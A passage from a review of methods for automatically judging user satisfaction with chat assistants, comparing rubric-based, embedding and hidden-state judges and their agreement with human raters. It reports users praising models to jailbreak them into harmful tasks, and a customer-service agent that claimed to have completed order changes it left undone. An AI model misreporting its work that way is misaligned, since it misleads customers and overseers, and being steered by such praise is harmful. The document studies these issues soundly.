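|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average score | 0.82 | 0.82 | none |
| GPT-3.5's expected satisfaction score | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Network with the satisfaction question only | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
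| LLM-Rubric, all nine questions | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

LLM-Rubric's error is less than half that of GPT-3.5's expected score, but GPT-3.5 did worse than a constant guess.

The low error is also hard to reconcile with the correlation. If the ratings have a standard deviation of s and their correlation with the predictions is r, the error can't be lower than s√(1 − r²). For the live conversations, s is about 0.8 and r is 0.35, so the minimum is about 0.75, far above the reported 0.42. Hashemi and colleagues write that their method explains about three quarters of the variance in the ratings, but a correlation of 0.35 corresponds to about 12%. Either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers calculated them in different ways that they don't describe. The correlation suggests that the judge is only modestly useful for ranking conversations, and the reported error needs checking before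 anyone relies on it.

Without the rater-specific weights, the network's correlation on live conversations fell from 0.35 to 0.20. Without the question about whether claims have citations, it fell to 0.08. One of the five systems that generated the training conversations never gave citations, and its conversations had an average satisfaction score of 2.3, compared with about 3 for the others. The network may therefore have partly learned to recognise that system.

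When the researchers gave the network the raters' own answers to the eight other questions, the correlation on live conversations rose to 0.72. This suggests that GPT-3.5's poor answers were a large part of the problem. Its answers on redundancy, length and the number of turns had almost no correlation with the raters'. A stronger model might do much better. But even with the raters' answers, about half of the variance in satisfaction remained unexplained, so these eight properties don't fully determine satisfaction.

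The rater-specific weights don't help with a user who is not in the network's training data. Hashemi and colleagues suggest averaging the predictions for a panel of trusted raters, but that estimates what the panel would think rather than what the new user would think. Wang and colleagues instead give the judge a user memory, a summary of one user's past conversations and ratings.

### Testing the criteria

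LLM-Rubric depends on its developers to think of the right questions. RUBICON, by Biyani and colleagues, instead uses GPT-4 to write a pool of candidate rubric items, then selects a subset of them.

GPT-4 first gives reasons for each label, as in SPUR, but the prompt also describes what a debugging assistant should do and asks how both the user and the assistant helped or hindered progress. GPT-4 then turns batches of reasons into criteria, with instructions to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which concern the quantity, quality, relevance and manner of what people say. One criterion is that the assistant "does not provide new or specific debugging guidance". After GPT-4 has removed duplicates, an algorithm builds the final rubric one item at a time. At each step it adds the item that best satisfies two aims:

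- The average score of good conversations should be far above that of bad ones.
- A single cut-off should divide the two groups sharply.

The cut-off itself is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores.

The 100 debugging conversations came from an assistant for the programming language C#. Two of the researchers labelled each conversation by whether the assistant had given concrete help with debugging, so the labels describe task success more than satisfaction. They labelled 20 conversations together and 20 independently, and divided the other 60 between them. They agreed on 17 of the 20 they labelled independently. They describe this as almost perfect agreement, but that figure doesn't correct for chance. Kappa, which does, would be about 0.70 if the labels were evenly split.

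Half of the conversations served as the test set, with 25 good and 25 bad ones.

| Rubric | Score gap | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR, learned from the debugging conversations | 3.0 | 58% | 64.4 |
| SPUR's published Copilot rubric | 11.0 | 70% | 74.6 |
| Copilot rubric, adapted by an engineer | 11.3 | 76% | 78.6 |
| RUBICON | 27.4 | 76% | 80.0 |
| Always "good" | 0 | 50% | 66.7 |

RUBICON labelled 38 of the 50 test conversations correctly. That was nine more than SPUR, but no more than the Copilot rubric after an engineer had replaced seven of its items. SPUR's F1 was lower than that of a judge that labels every conversation good. Fifty training conversations may be too few for SPUR, since the rubric from Copilot's general conversations did better.

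Most of RUBICON's accuracy came from the description of the debugging task. Without that description, accuracy fell to 52%, and without the maxims as well, it fell to 50%. This last version labelled every conversation good, but its score gap was still 15.7, five times SPUR's. The selection algorithm mattered less, as three alternatives had accuracies between 72% and 76%.

Biyani and colleagues also report that RUBICON can label 84% of conversations with a precision of at least 90%, compared with 28% for SPUR. That seems to require choosing cut-offs using the test labels. With the cut-off learned from the training data, only 24 of the 35 conversations that RUBICON labeled good were actually good.

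Kim and colleagues also test their criteria, but score conversations without a large language model. Their method, PRAISE, uses short descriptions of what a user does, called strategies, such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly". It starts with three to five strategies written by people and then repeats a cycle:

1. GPT-4 proposes five new strategies after seeing which earlier ones helped and which did not.
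2. GPT-3.5 writes five messages that a user might send in each case. For gratitude, one might be "I really appreciate your help".
3. An embedding model measures how similar each real user message is to the invented ones. The sum of the five similarities is the message's score for that strategy.
4. A logistic regression predicts SAT, neutral or DSAT from the scores. A strategy stays if it improves the prediction on separate validation data, and only the 30 or 50 most influential survive.

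About one time in ten, and more often when progress stalls, the prompt includes a request for strategies that seem unrelated to satisfaction. The cycle runs up to 50 times. After that, scoring new messages takes little compute because it requires only an embedding and the regression.

The table gives F1 averaged equally over the three classes, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|
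| PRAISE, up to 50 strategies | 57.3 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| ASAP | 54.9 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| USDA | 48.9 | 57.0 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4 with three examples | 43.8 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| SPUR | 36.4 | 32.1 | 42.3 |

PRAISE's lead over ASAP on SGD is small enough to be due to chance, since the test set has only about 930 messages. PRAISE's accuracy was 60% on MWOZ and 66% on the other two datasets, compared with 40% to 50% for always answering SAT.

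Kim and colleagues' labeling method probably limits how well any judge can do. They averaged the ratings for each message and labeled averages above 3 as SAT and below 3 as DSAT, so two ratings of 3 and one of 4 produce a SAT label. Although 3 is by far the most common rating in the whole collection, only 27% to 32% of these messages are labeled neutral. Much of the test therefore consists of predicting which way one rater leaned.

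PRAISE can list the strategies that best match a message, but the list may be wrong even when the label is right. In one example, a hotel doesn't offer daily housekeeping and the user replies, "Yes that will work, please book." PRAISE correctly labels this SAT, but one of its three reasons is that the user thanks the assistant for patience, which the user didn't do. The method measures whether a message resembles what a grateful user might write, without checking whether the description is true.

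SPUR's results also depend on the neutral band that Kim and colleagues added, choosing its width on the validation data. The band works well only if neutral messages score around zero, but No Frustration alone could raise a plain request for an address several points above zero. A band wide enough to make that request neutral would also make mild complaints neutral if they scored just below zero. Separate cut-offs for SAT and DSAT would have avoided this problem. SPUR's recall, averaged over the classes, was 36% to 47%, compared with 33% for giving every message the same label.

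### Estimators without written criteria

USDA and ASAP learn directly from labelled dialogues. Both use BERT, a small language model from 2018, to turn each exchange into numbers, and another network to combine the exchanges.

*User Satisfaction Estimation with Sequential Dialogue Act Modeling in Goal-oriented Conversational Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces USDA, an estimator built around dialogue acts. These are labels for what a user is doing in a message, such as adding details or asking for a human agent. In the paper's example, two customer-service chats both end with a request for a human agent, but the satisfied customer had moved naturally from one topic to another, while the dissatisfied one had repeated some of the same acts. USDA therefore learns to recognise acts and estimate satisfaction together. One part of the network models the sequence of acts, another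 models the content, and a learned weight determines how much each contributes. If the acts have not been labelled, USDA groups similar messages and uses the groups instead.

ASAP, introduced in *Modeling User Satisfaction Dynamics in Dialogue via Hawkes Process* (Ye, Hu and Yilmaz, 2023), adds the idea that satisfaction at one turn depends on satisfaction at earlier turns. It adapts the Hawkes process, a statistical model in which past events change the chance of later ones. An ordinary Hawkes process also predicts when the next event will happen, but in ASAP exactly one event happens at each turn: the user is satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. ASAP scores these three possibilities using the current dialogue and its own estimates for the turns so far, then converts the scores to probabilities. In the spreadsheet conversation, its estimate after "ok thanks" could take into account that the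 user had probably been dissatisfied one turn before. An early mistake could also affect later estimates.

Ye and colleagues report an average F1 of 55.0 for ASAP on MWOZ, compared with 48.9 for USDA and 45.9 for BERT alone. On JDDC, a collection of Chinese customer-service chats, the figures were 65.3, 61.7 and 59.5. Neither ASAP nor USDA produces a written explanation of its estimates, although USDA's predicted acts may offer some clues.

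*BoRP*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a more recent attempt to avoid written judgments. It uses a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it reads. BoRP adds a positively worded prompt to a conversation, then a negatively worded one, and subtracts one resulting hidden state from the other. The subtraction should remove the topic information that both states share. A small regression then converts the difference to a score from 1 to 5.

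The regression learns from about 700 conversations with outside ratings, which human experts gave by following a rubric. A language model drafted the rubric from extreme examples, and staff could then add their knowledge of the product. On the same kind of data, BoRP's scores agreed with the experts' at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 (a measure similar to quadratic weighted kappa). The same 14-billion-parameter model reached only 0.62 when it wrote its scores out, and the larger Qwen3-Max reached 0.73.

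BoRP learned the experts' scale from several hundred labelled conversations, though, while the Qwen models that wrote scores had no such training. Fitting the Qwen models' scores to the same labels, much as LLM-Rubric does, would show how much of BoRP's gain comes from the hidden states. BoRP's result fell to 0.62 when the researchers trained the regression without correcting for the large number of middling scores, so how the regression is fitted also matters.

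BoRP's low cost and its best result come from different versions. Scoring 100,000 conversations costs about $4 with an 8-billion-parameter model, whose alpha was 0.73, compared with $124 for Qwen3-Max at the same level of agreement. BoRP gives no reasons for its scores, but it can flag doubtful ones by comparing estimates from an intermediate layer and the final layer of the model. A company could send those to a person or a more expensive judge. The researchers expect BoRP to be less effective on single exchanges without feedback from the user, and they recommend a judge that reasons explicitly for tasks such as debugging.

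### Comparing the methods

All of these methods need satisfaction or quality labels, unlike some of the unusual-message detectors that Saito and colleagues tried. The methods differ in how they use the labels and in what a developer can learn from the result.

| Method | What it learns from the labels | Labels in its main tests | What it can explain | Model that scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | The rubric | Thumbs ratings and outside ratings | Score for each item | GPT-4 |
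| LLM-Rubric | How each rater combines nine answers | 741 outside ratings for training, 223 users' own for testing | Answers to the nine questions | GPT-3.5 and a small network |
| RUBICON | The rubric and the cut-off | 100 conversations labelled by two of the researchers | Score for each item | GPT-4 |
| PRAISE | The strategies and their weights | Outside ratings of 7,304 to 9,316 messages per collection | Similarity to each strategy | Embedding model and regression |
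| USDA | The whole network | Outside ratings, with act labels if available | Predicted dialogue acts | BERT-based network |
| ASAP | The whole network | Outside ratings of each turn | How the estimate changes over time | BERT-based network |
| BoRP | A regression on hidden states | About 700 expert scores | Only how doubtful a score is | Qwen model and regression |

The published results don't put these methods in a reliable order. For example, in earlier tests by Lin and colleagues, SPUR beat ASAP by 6 to 8 points on MWOZ, SGD and ReDial. In later tests by Kim and colleagues, ASAP beat SPUR by 18 to 30 points on the same three collections. Lin and colleagues trained on about 60 to 80 conversations per collection and classified whole conversations as SAT or DSAT. Kim and colleagues trained on about 800 and classified single messages, with neutral as a third class. They also averaged F1 equally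 over the classes instead of weighting it by class size. Each method's design suits the conditions of the tests in which it scored higher.

The studies also used different models, which makes their results even harder to compare. GPT-3.5 failed to predict satisfaction in the LLM-Rubric study, but that is little evidence of what a current model could do with the same nine questions. BoRP was compared with Qwen models and a specialised judge built on one of them, because restrictions on where the data could be sent excluded models such as GPT-5.

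Selecting rubric items by how well they work seems sensible for a company that has a few hundred labels and needs explanations, since it costs little more than SPUR. With thousands of labels, a fitted classifier is likely to be cheaper and more accurate. But apart from SPUR's results on Copilot and LLM-Rubric's on 223 conversations with assigned topics, these tests measure agreement with people other than the user.

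## What users' own words reveal

Users who dislike a reply do not always show it in what they write. Felt satisfaction is the user's opinion of the reply, and expressed satisfaction is the part of that opinion that appears in the transcript. A satisfaction judge has access only to expressed satisfaction, so its accuracy depends on how closely that matches felt satisfaction.

To find out, a researcher needs some source for users' feelings other than the transcript. In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) paid people to search the past 30 days of their ChatGPT history for replies that had dissatisfied them. Participants rated their dissatisfaction with each reply, explained it, and pointed out the later message, if any, in which they had tried to fix the problem. After cleaning, the dataset held 377 dissatisfying replies from 249 conversations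 by 94 users.

Dissatisfied users often did not try to fix the problem, and when they did, 72% of the dissatisfaction remained unresolved. Users who knew little about language models often did nothing or reused an earlier prompt. A judge that looks for complaints would therefore probably miss dissatisfaction more often among inexperienced users than among experts.

The users' own labels are imperfect. Participants were recalling events up to a month old, and they earned an extra £0.75 for most additional disliked replies they submitted, which gave them a reason to find more. In a few cases, the researchers also overruled the user, removing a reply because they found the user's dissatisfaction "unconvincing".

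### Six cues, each with two readings

Satisfaction judges mostly rely on a handful of cues in the user's behaviour. Each of them fits a satisfied user and a dissatisfied one.

| What the user does | If satisfied | If dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Says thanks | The problem is solved | The user is politely ending a conversation that isn't helping |
| Asks a follow-up question | A good answer made the user curious | The answer left out something the user needed |
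| Rephrases the request | The reply helped the user see what to ask for | The assistant misunderstood |
| Corrects the assistant | The draft needs one small change | The user no longer trusts the reply |
| Changes the topic | The first task is finished | The user has given up on it |
| Leaves | The user has what they came for | The user is looking for help elsewhere |

A user's thanks is probably the most reliable sign of satisfaction. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, describes messages such as "okay thank you" as often closing a successful exchange. The spreadsheet user's "ok thanks" is almost the same message, but she could also have written it out of politeness after giving up.

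Users also sometimes praise a model to influence what it does next. Liu and colleagues studied feedback in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, the second of which comes from a website where people compare language models. In LMSYS, they found that many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its safety rules. Some users praised the model to encourage it to continue with a harmful task. Other users in these collections were pleased that the model had not refused an inappropriate request, and a judge would be right to count their praise as satisfaction.

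Researchers disagree about what a follow-up question means. SPUR's Copilot rubric counts it as a sign of satisfaction, while Liu and colleagues count a request for something missing, such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", as negative feedback. Either reading can be right, depending on the user, and the wording may not show which applies. In one conversation in the dataset by Kim, Lee and colleagues, a user collecting unusual uses for a brick asked for "10 more", received ten, and then wrote "5 more". The user had marked the ten ideas as dissatisfying, even though asking for more looks like a sign of enjoying the list.

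The choice also affects how much feedback researchers find. Liu and colleagues read 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. Shi and colleagues, using an adapted SPUR rubric, found a signal in only about one in eight of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Liu's small sample may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from what each group counted.

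Hiring people to rate the first answer doesn't fully resolve the ambiguity. *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024) took 2,300 pairs of consecutive queries from a conversational search service run by the Korean company Naver and had outside evaluators rate the answer between them. The researchers dropped 239 cases where the evaluators couldn't tell what the user wanted or thought the answer had failed completely. The study therefore leaves out some of the follow-ups most likely to come from dissatisfied users.

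Rephrasing and correction are better evidence of dissatisfaction, but they don't always show what caused it. One student in the ChatGPT study wrote, "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong", and was dissatisfied whether or not the assistant was right. In *Understanding and Predicting User Dissatisfaction in a Neural Generative Chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) found that users expressed more dissatisfaction when the chatbot made errors. Some types of dissatisfaction, such as objections about privacy, also depended on the user's attitudes and on whether the chatbot had failed to address earlier dissatisfaction. A turn-level judge could therefore wrongly attribute to one reply an annoyance that began several turns before.

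*TRACE* (2026), a system that looks for the causes of failures in conversations with AI agents, treats the last two cues only as negative signs. It takes an abrupt change of topic as a hint that the user gave up. It gives an abrupt end to a session full weight, the same as a thumbs-down, and either of these is enough to send the session for analysis.

Dissatisfied users often leave without replying. For their experiment on the English part of the ChatGPT dissatisfaction dataset, Saito and colleagues had to drop 50 of 157 conversations because the user wrote nothing after the disliked reply. But every conversation in the dataset contains a disliked reply, so this figure doesn't show how many of the users who leave are dissatisfied. If a third of dissatisfied users leave without replying, and half of satisfied users do so because they have their answer, then leaving is weak evidence of satisfaction.

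### Feedback that a model fails to spot

Even when users express an opinion, a model may not recognise it. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as praise, no feedback, or one of four types of negative feedback: rephrasing, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. Negative feedback was common in later messages, and praise was rare. Two of the researchers independently labelled about 54 of the conversations and agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (kappa = 0.70).

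GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much worse. With the researchers' improved prompt, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. By the paper's counts, at least 61% of all the messages contained feedback, so flagging every message would have been at least as precise and would have missed nothing. Oddly, the model was also less accurate on what should be the easier task. It was right 42% of the time when it only had to say whether there was feedback, and 55% of the time when it also had to say whether the feedback was positive or negative.

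A current model would probably do better than this detector. But Liu and colleagues used it to collect the examples for their larger analysis, which included the link between praise and jailbreaking. They confirmed that link by reading some of the conversations, which is better evidence than the automatic labels.

### Dissatisfaction in ChatGPT users' next messages

Liu and colleagues labelled what users expressed, whereas Saito and colleagues used participants' own marks to test whether a model can detect what users felt. Saito and colleagues count a message as dissatisfied if it directly follows a reply the participant disliked, even if the message contains no complaint. This applies to 17.8% of messages.

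The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for four inputs. The third model, Local Outlier Factor, is a standard method for finding unusual data. It converts the text to an embedding and gives a high score if the embedding lies in an emptier region than its neighbours do. It is not trained on labels showing which messages express dissatisfaction.

| Text the model reads | Small trained model (BERT-small) | GPT-5.1, no examples | Local Outlier Factor |
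|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's reply | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| User's next message | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Reply and next message | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| User's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |
| Random ranking | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

The trained model did about equally well with every input. Local Outlier Factor did little better than chance with the user's next message alone, but almost matched the trained model when it also had the user's previous message. Saito and colleagues suggest two reasons.

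Short messages need to be read in context. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, received one, and replied "SHORTER". The word means little by itself, but after the original request it is clearly a demand for something different. Dissatisfied users may also change how they write. Another user asked how to uninstall a program, got general advice, and wrote, "Isnt there other way to delete it". The two messages were unusually different according to a measure of writing style.

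To test these ideas, the researchers compared two groups of dissatisfied messages. The first group had 30 messages whose scores had risen when the previous message was added. The second had 24 messages that scored high with or without it. Messages in the first group were shorter, averaging 10 words compared with 28, and differed more in style from the message before.

This may be one finding rather than two, because the style measure averages over the words in a message. That makes it less stable for a ten-word message than for a long one, so short messages will tend to look like a change of style. The comparison also shows only which dissatisfied messages the method catches. It leaves out satisfied users, who may change their style just as often. The brick enthusiast's "10 more" and "5 more" were almost identical in style, and Local Outlier Factor missed the dissatisfaction.

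The 32.8% is also the best of eight combinations of detector and embedding, so some of its lead is probably luck. The other seven scored between 21.2% and 29.6% with the same two messages, and Local Outlier Factor itself scored only 22.0% with a different embedding.

GPT-5.1's results need a different caution. The prompt asked for a label of 1 or 0, so GPT-5.1 could only sort messages into two groups, while the other models ranked them. This limits the area it can reach. For example, it would score 25.9% if it found half of the dissatisfied messages and 34% of its flags were correct:

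0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.178 = 0.259.

The first term covers the messages the model flagged. The second covers the dissatisfied messages it didn't flag, which it can't separate from the satisfied ones. If it had given each message a score from 0 to 100, its area under the curve might have been higher.

The prompt also instructed GPT-5.1 to label users as dissatisfied if they "might be" dissatisfied. That could help explain why it did worse when it also saw the assistant's reply. The reply can provide more reasons why the user might be unhappy, and a judge that flags nearly everyone scores close to the base rate. The researchers' explanation, that GPT-5.1 mistook changes of topic for displeasure, could also be true.

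The sample limits all of these results. Messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data, so a trained model might learn to recognise a conversation in which the user had marked many replies. This would help explain why it did so well without reading the user's words. The researchers treated unmarked replies as satisfactory, although participants may have overlooked some. They also had to leave out the 50 conversations that ended with a disliked reply, which are probably the hardest to judge. In a few other languages, where they had even less data, the previous message did not help in the same way.

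The researchers also noticed that some very similar messages had opposite labels, because one user was dissatisfied and another wasn't.

### How the next message changes a rater's mind

Human raters also have to decide how much weight to give the user's reaction. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, had crowdworkers and GPT-3.5 rate 100 film recommendations on a scale from 0 to 100, some with the user's next message and some without it. In one example, a user wants a "light but thought-provoking" film similar to *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and the system suggests *The Matrix*. A rater might well find that reasonable before reading the user's reply, which says the film wasn't what they had in mind and asks for films by Christopher Nolan.

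Before workers saw the user's next message, they rated usefulness much as they rated relevance, with medians of 70 and 71. Seeing the message lowered the median for usefulness to 56, but the median for relevance only to 65. The message could show that the user had already watched a suitable film or disliked something about it. Sometimes workers instead gave high scores to an irrelevant suggestion because the user had accepted it.

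Some of this effect comes from the instructions, which told workers to rely on the user's next message when judging usefulness. The study shows that people can use the message when asked, but not how much they would use it otherwise.

Siro and colleagues also compared the ratings with satisfaction ratings from two experts. The correlation between the workers' usefulness ratings and the experts' ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.66 when the workers had the next message. GPT-3.5's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.41 with the message. The researchers conclude that people adapt their ratings to the user in a way that language models don't. With 100 recommendations, both changes could be due to chance, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model. But in the test by Saito and colleagues, GPT-5.1 also did no better with more of the conversation.

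The paper also reports that the user's next message helped workers agree when the request was vague or complex, but the evidence for this is weak. Across all the recommendations, agreement fell when workers saw the message, slightly for usefulness (from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.56) and more for relevance (from 0.70 to 0.57). Of the roughly 50 recommendations in the half with the most disagreement on usefulness, 22 moved into the half with the least once workers saw the message. About 25 would have moved if disagreement varied at random between the two conditions.

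### Thumbs lean positive, written feedback leans negative

A company gets a different impression of user feedback from counting thumbs than from reading what users write. Lin and colleagues ran their classifiers for gratitude and negative feedback on a week of Copilot conversations and found that users gave more of their positive feedback with the thumbs and more of their negative feedback in writing.

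One likely reason is that a written complaint can produce a better answer, while a thumbs-down doesn't change the conversation. A satisfied user has less reason to write more, and a click takes little effort. Praise was also rare in the conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, which fits this explanation.

The size of the difference is less certain because Lin and colleagues published only relative figures, and because the balance between positive and negative written feedback depends on how sensitive each classifier is. A stricter gratitude classifier would make the written feedback look more negative even if users wrote exactly the same things. Gratitude is only one way to show satisfaction. A user who accepts a suggestion and moves on to the next step wouldn't count as positive feedback.

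### Learning from people who choose to rate

If satisfied users are more likely than dissatisfied ones to leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a judge trained on those ratings will start with too high an estimate of satisfaction. It may also learn the wrong meaning for some cues. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 users, of whom 7,000 are satisfied. It assumes that 3% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users rate the conversation, and that dissatisfied users who rate are more likely to complain in writing than those who don't.

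| | Users who rate | Users who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 210 | 6,790 |
| Dissatisfied | 30 | 2,970 |
| Satisfied, no written complaint | 200 | 6,600 |
| Dissatisfied, no written complaint | 10 | 2,000 |
| Share satisfied when there is no complaint | 95% | 77% |

A judge trained on users who leave ratings would learn that a user who doesn't complain is satisfied 95% of the time, but among users who don't leave ratings, the correct figure for those who don't complain is 77%.

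Some of this error comes from the base rate, because 87.5% of the ratings are positive but only about 70% of the users who don't rate are satisfied. If the company knew the true share, it could correct the judge's estimate down to 87%. The remaining ten points arise because two-thirds of the dissatisfied users who rate also complain in the conversation, but only about a third of those who don't rate do. To correct for that, the company would need to know how often dissatisfied users complain when they don't rate.

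The company wouldn't notice the problem by testing the judge on held-out thumbs ratings, because those came from the same sort of people as the training ratings. The judge could look well calibrated on rated conversations and still overestimate the satisfaction of the 98% of users who didn't rate.

The real bias could be smaller or go in the other direction. On a product where most of the users who click are angry, a judge could learn to underestimate satisfaction. The Copilot comparison shows that thumbs and written feedback differ, but not whether people who click are more satisfied than those who don't.

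Asking a random sample of users to rate their conversation would make the ratings more representative, although many would decline. Researchers can also pay participants to rate every reply, as Wang and colleagues did, so that participants don't choose whether to rate. But someone who plans a trip because a study asked them to may be easier to please than someone who needs to travel.

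## Agreement with outside raters, and what it leaves out

Researchers usually test a satisfaction judge against outside ratings. High agreement doesn't show that the judge measures satisfaction, because a measurement can be reliable without being valid.

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when it is repeated or when a different rater makes it, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose three people and a language-model judge read the spreadsheet conversation, see that it ends with "ok thanks", and mark the user as satisfied. Their ratings agree, and would still agree if she had in fact given up at step two of the import procedure. All four assumed that thanks mean satisfaction, so comparing their ratings can't show whether that assumption is wrong.

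*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which applies measurement theory to language-model judges, lists several kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid. One is that its scores correlate with other measurements of the same thing. Another is that they predict observable facts they should predict. Agreement with outside raters is evidence of the first kind, but only if the raters' scores reflect how users felt.

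In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a consistent but invalid judge to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They asked seven language-model judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, then edited the claims and asked again. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't have mattered, such as a change of format, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have, such as deleting a "may". The same test would suit judges that estimate user satisfaction, although these judges did not. Changing "ok thanks" to "okay, thank you" in a transcript should leave the satisfaction score the same, while adding "I'll just retype them" should lower it.

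### Judges that agree with people more than people do

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) tested whether a booking assistant does better if it adapts to the user's personality. Language models played both sides of 9,000 dialogues about hotels and restaurants. Each simulated user had one of ten traits, such as extraversion or disagreeableness. Some assistants had no information about the trait, some had instructions to adapt to whatever they noticed in the conversation, and some were told the trait. Two judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, then compared pairs of dialogues and chose the assistant the user would have found more satisfying, or called a tie.

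For 175 of the pairs, the researchers asked two paid annotators per pair the same question. The table shows how often they agreed, with the figures for the two judges averaged.

| | Judge and annotator | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 59.0% (kappa 0.34) | 47.4% (kappa 0.19) |
| Ties removed | 76.3% (kappa 0.53) | 65.1% (kappa 0.30) |

A judge can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, partly because of how agreement is counted when annotators split. The published percentages imply that the two annotators chose opposite assistants in about 38 pairs. On each of those pairs, a judge that picks either assistant agrees with one of the two annotators, even though they disagree with each other.

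A simple model gives almost exactly the reported figures. Suppose each annotator picks the assistant that most people would pick 77.5% of the time, and that one annotator's lapses have nothing to do with the other's. Two annotators agree if both make the popular choice or both miss it, which happens in

0.775² + 0.225² ≈ 0.65

of pairs. A judge that always makes the popular choice agrees with each annotator 77.5% of the time. The reported values are 65.1% and 76.3%. Real pairs aren't all equally hard, so the model is only a rough guide, but it shows that a judge can get these results by being good at guessing what most readers would say. It needs no special insight into the user.

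A judge can agree more closely with the average of several raters than the raters agree with each other. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two clinically trained raters looked for replies that endorsed a distressed person's view of events. The raters' agreement with each other was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.40, while two language-model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the raters' average. Chi and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models did better than the experts, because averaging removes some of each rater's individual error.

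In the booking study, the judges differed most from people on ties. Annotators answered "About the same" in 22% of their ratings, while Gemma 4 called a tie in only one of the 175 pairs (0.6%) and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%. By the published figures, both annotators saw no difference in about 12 pairs. A company that uses such a judge to compare two versions of an assistant would often get a winner where readers see none. If the judge picks these winners at random, they should roughly cancel out over many pairs. But if it slightly prefers something like warmer wording, the company would see a difference in satisfaction that users may not feel.

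Using two judges may help. Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini agreed on 74% of pairs, and on those pairs they matched 83.2% of the annotators' ratings, excluding ties. Counting the judges' disagreements as ties would give a tie rate of about 26%, close to the annotators' own, but nobody has checked whether the judges disagree on the same pairs that the annotators rated as ties.

Shoaeinaeini and colleagues call their measure an "observer judgment of presumed satisfaction" because no real user rated anything. They also told both the judges and the annotators to ignore whether the task had succeeded, so an annotator following the instructions could prefer an assistant for its pleasant manner even if it booked the wrong hotel.

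### The satisfaction-success gap

In *GAUGE*, Amazon researchers Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) measured how often this happens. They examined a common way of choosing between versions of a customer-service agent. Simulated customers talk to each version, a language-model judge scores the transcripts, and the company releases the version with the higher score. This saves the company from running a study with real customers for every change, but it is reliable only if the higher-scoring version also works better.

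The study tested 25 agent configurations built from models by six providers. The agents handled retail and airline requests from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to change orders and bookings. The benchmark determines success without using anyone's opinion of the conversation, mainly by checking whether the database ends up in the required state. Some retail tasks also involve a check by a language model.

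Three people rated 150 transcripts for satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing whether the task had succeeded. Their ratings were consistent (Krippendorff's alpha 0.79, with a correlation between humans of about 0.85). Ratings from two language-model judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had correlations of 0.846 and 0.827 with the panel's, so by the usual standard of agreement with human raters, the models were about as good as another person.

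Neither the panel nor the judges that matched its ratings could tell which customers had got what they asked for. Of the 40 conversations that the panel rated 5 or higher, 23 had failed.

| Panel's rating | Failed | Succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (5 or higher) | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Lower than 5 | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All 150 | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

The 57.5% means little without the base rate, because most conversations in the sample failed. The failure rates in the two rows are nearly identical, so knowing that the panel considered a conversation satisfying does not help predict whether the task was done. Bodhwani and colleagues call this the satisfaction-success gap. Across all 150 transcripts, the rank correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147, which is not clearly different from zero.

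The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would come back. None of these correlated more than weakly with success, and the correlation was slightly negative even for helpfulness. The five ratings correlated strongly with each other, so they probably reflect one general impression of the conversation.

One customer in the retail tests asked how many T-shirt options the shop had and wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple shirt. The agent verified his identity, listed the options and reported that it had completed both modifications. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. The agent had left one pending order unchanged, but no reader could have known this from the conversation.

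### Talk alone and the full record

Bodhwani and colleagues used two sets of instructions for their language-model judges. One has the judge act as a shopper who sees only the messages between the customer and the agent. The other has it act as an operations supervisor who also sees the customer's goal and every tool call, such as a database update. The table shows their results on the full set of about 3,700 conversations, in which failure was less common than in the panel's sample.

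| | Talk-only judge | Full-record judge |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to rate | How the conversation felt | Policy, resolution, efficiency and manner |
| Failure rate when it gave a high score | 32.7% | 20.0% |
| Failure rate of all conversations | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Chance that a success outscores a failure | 49% | 73% |

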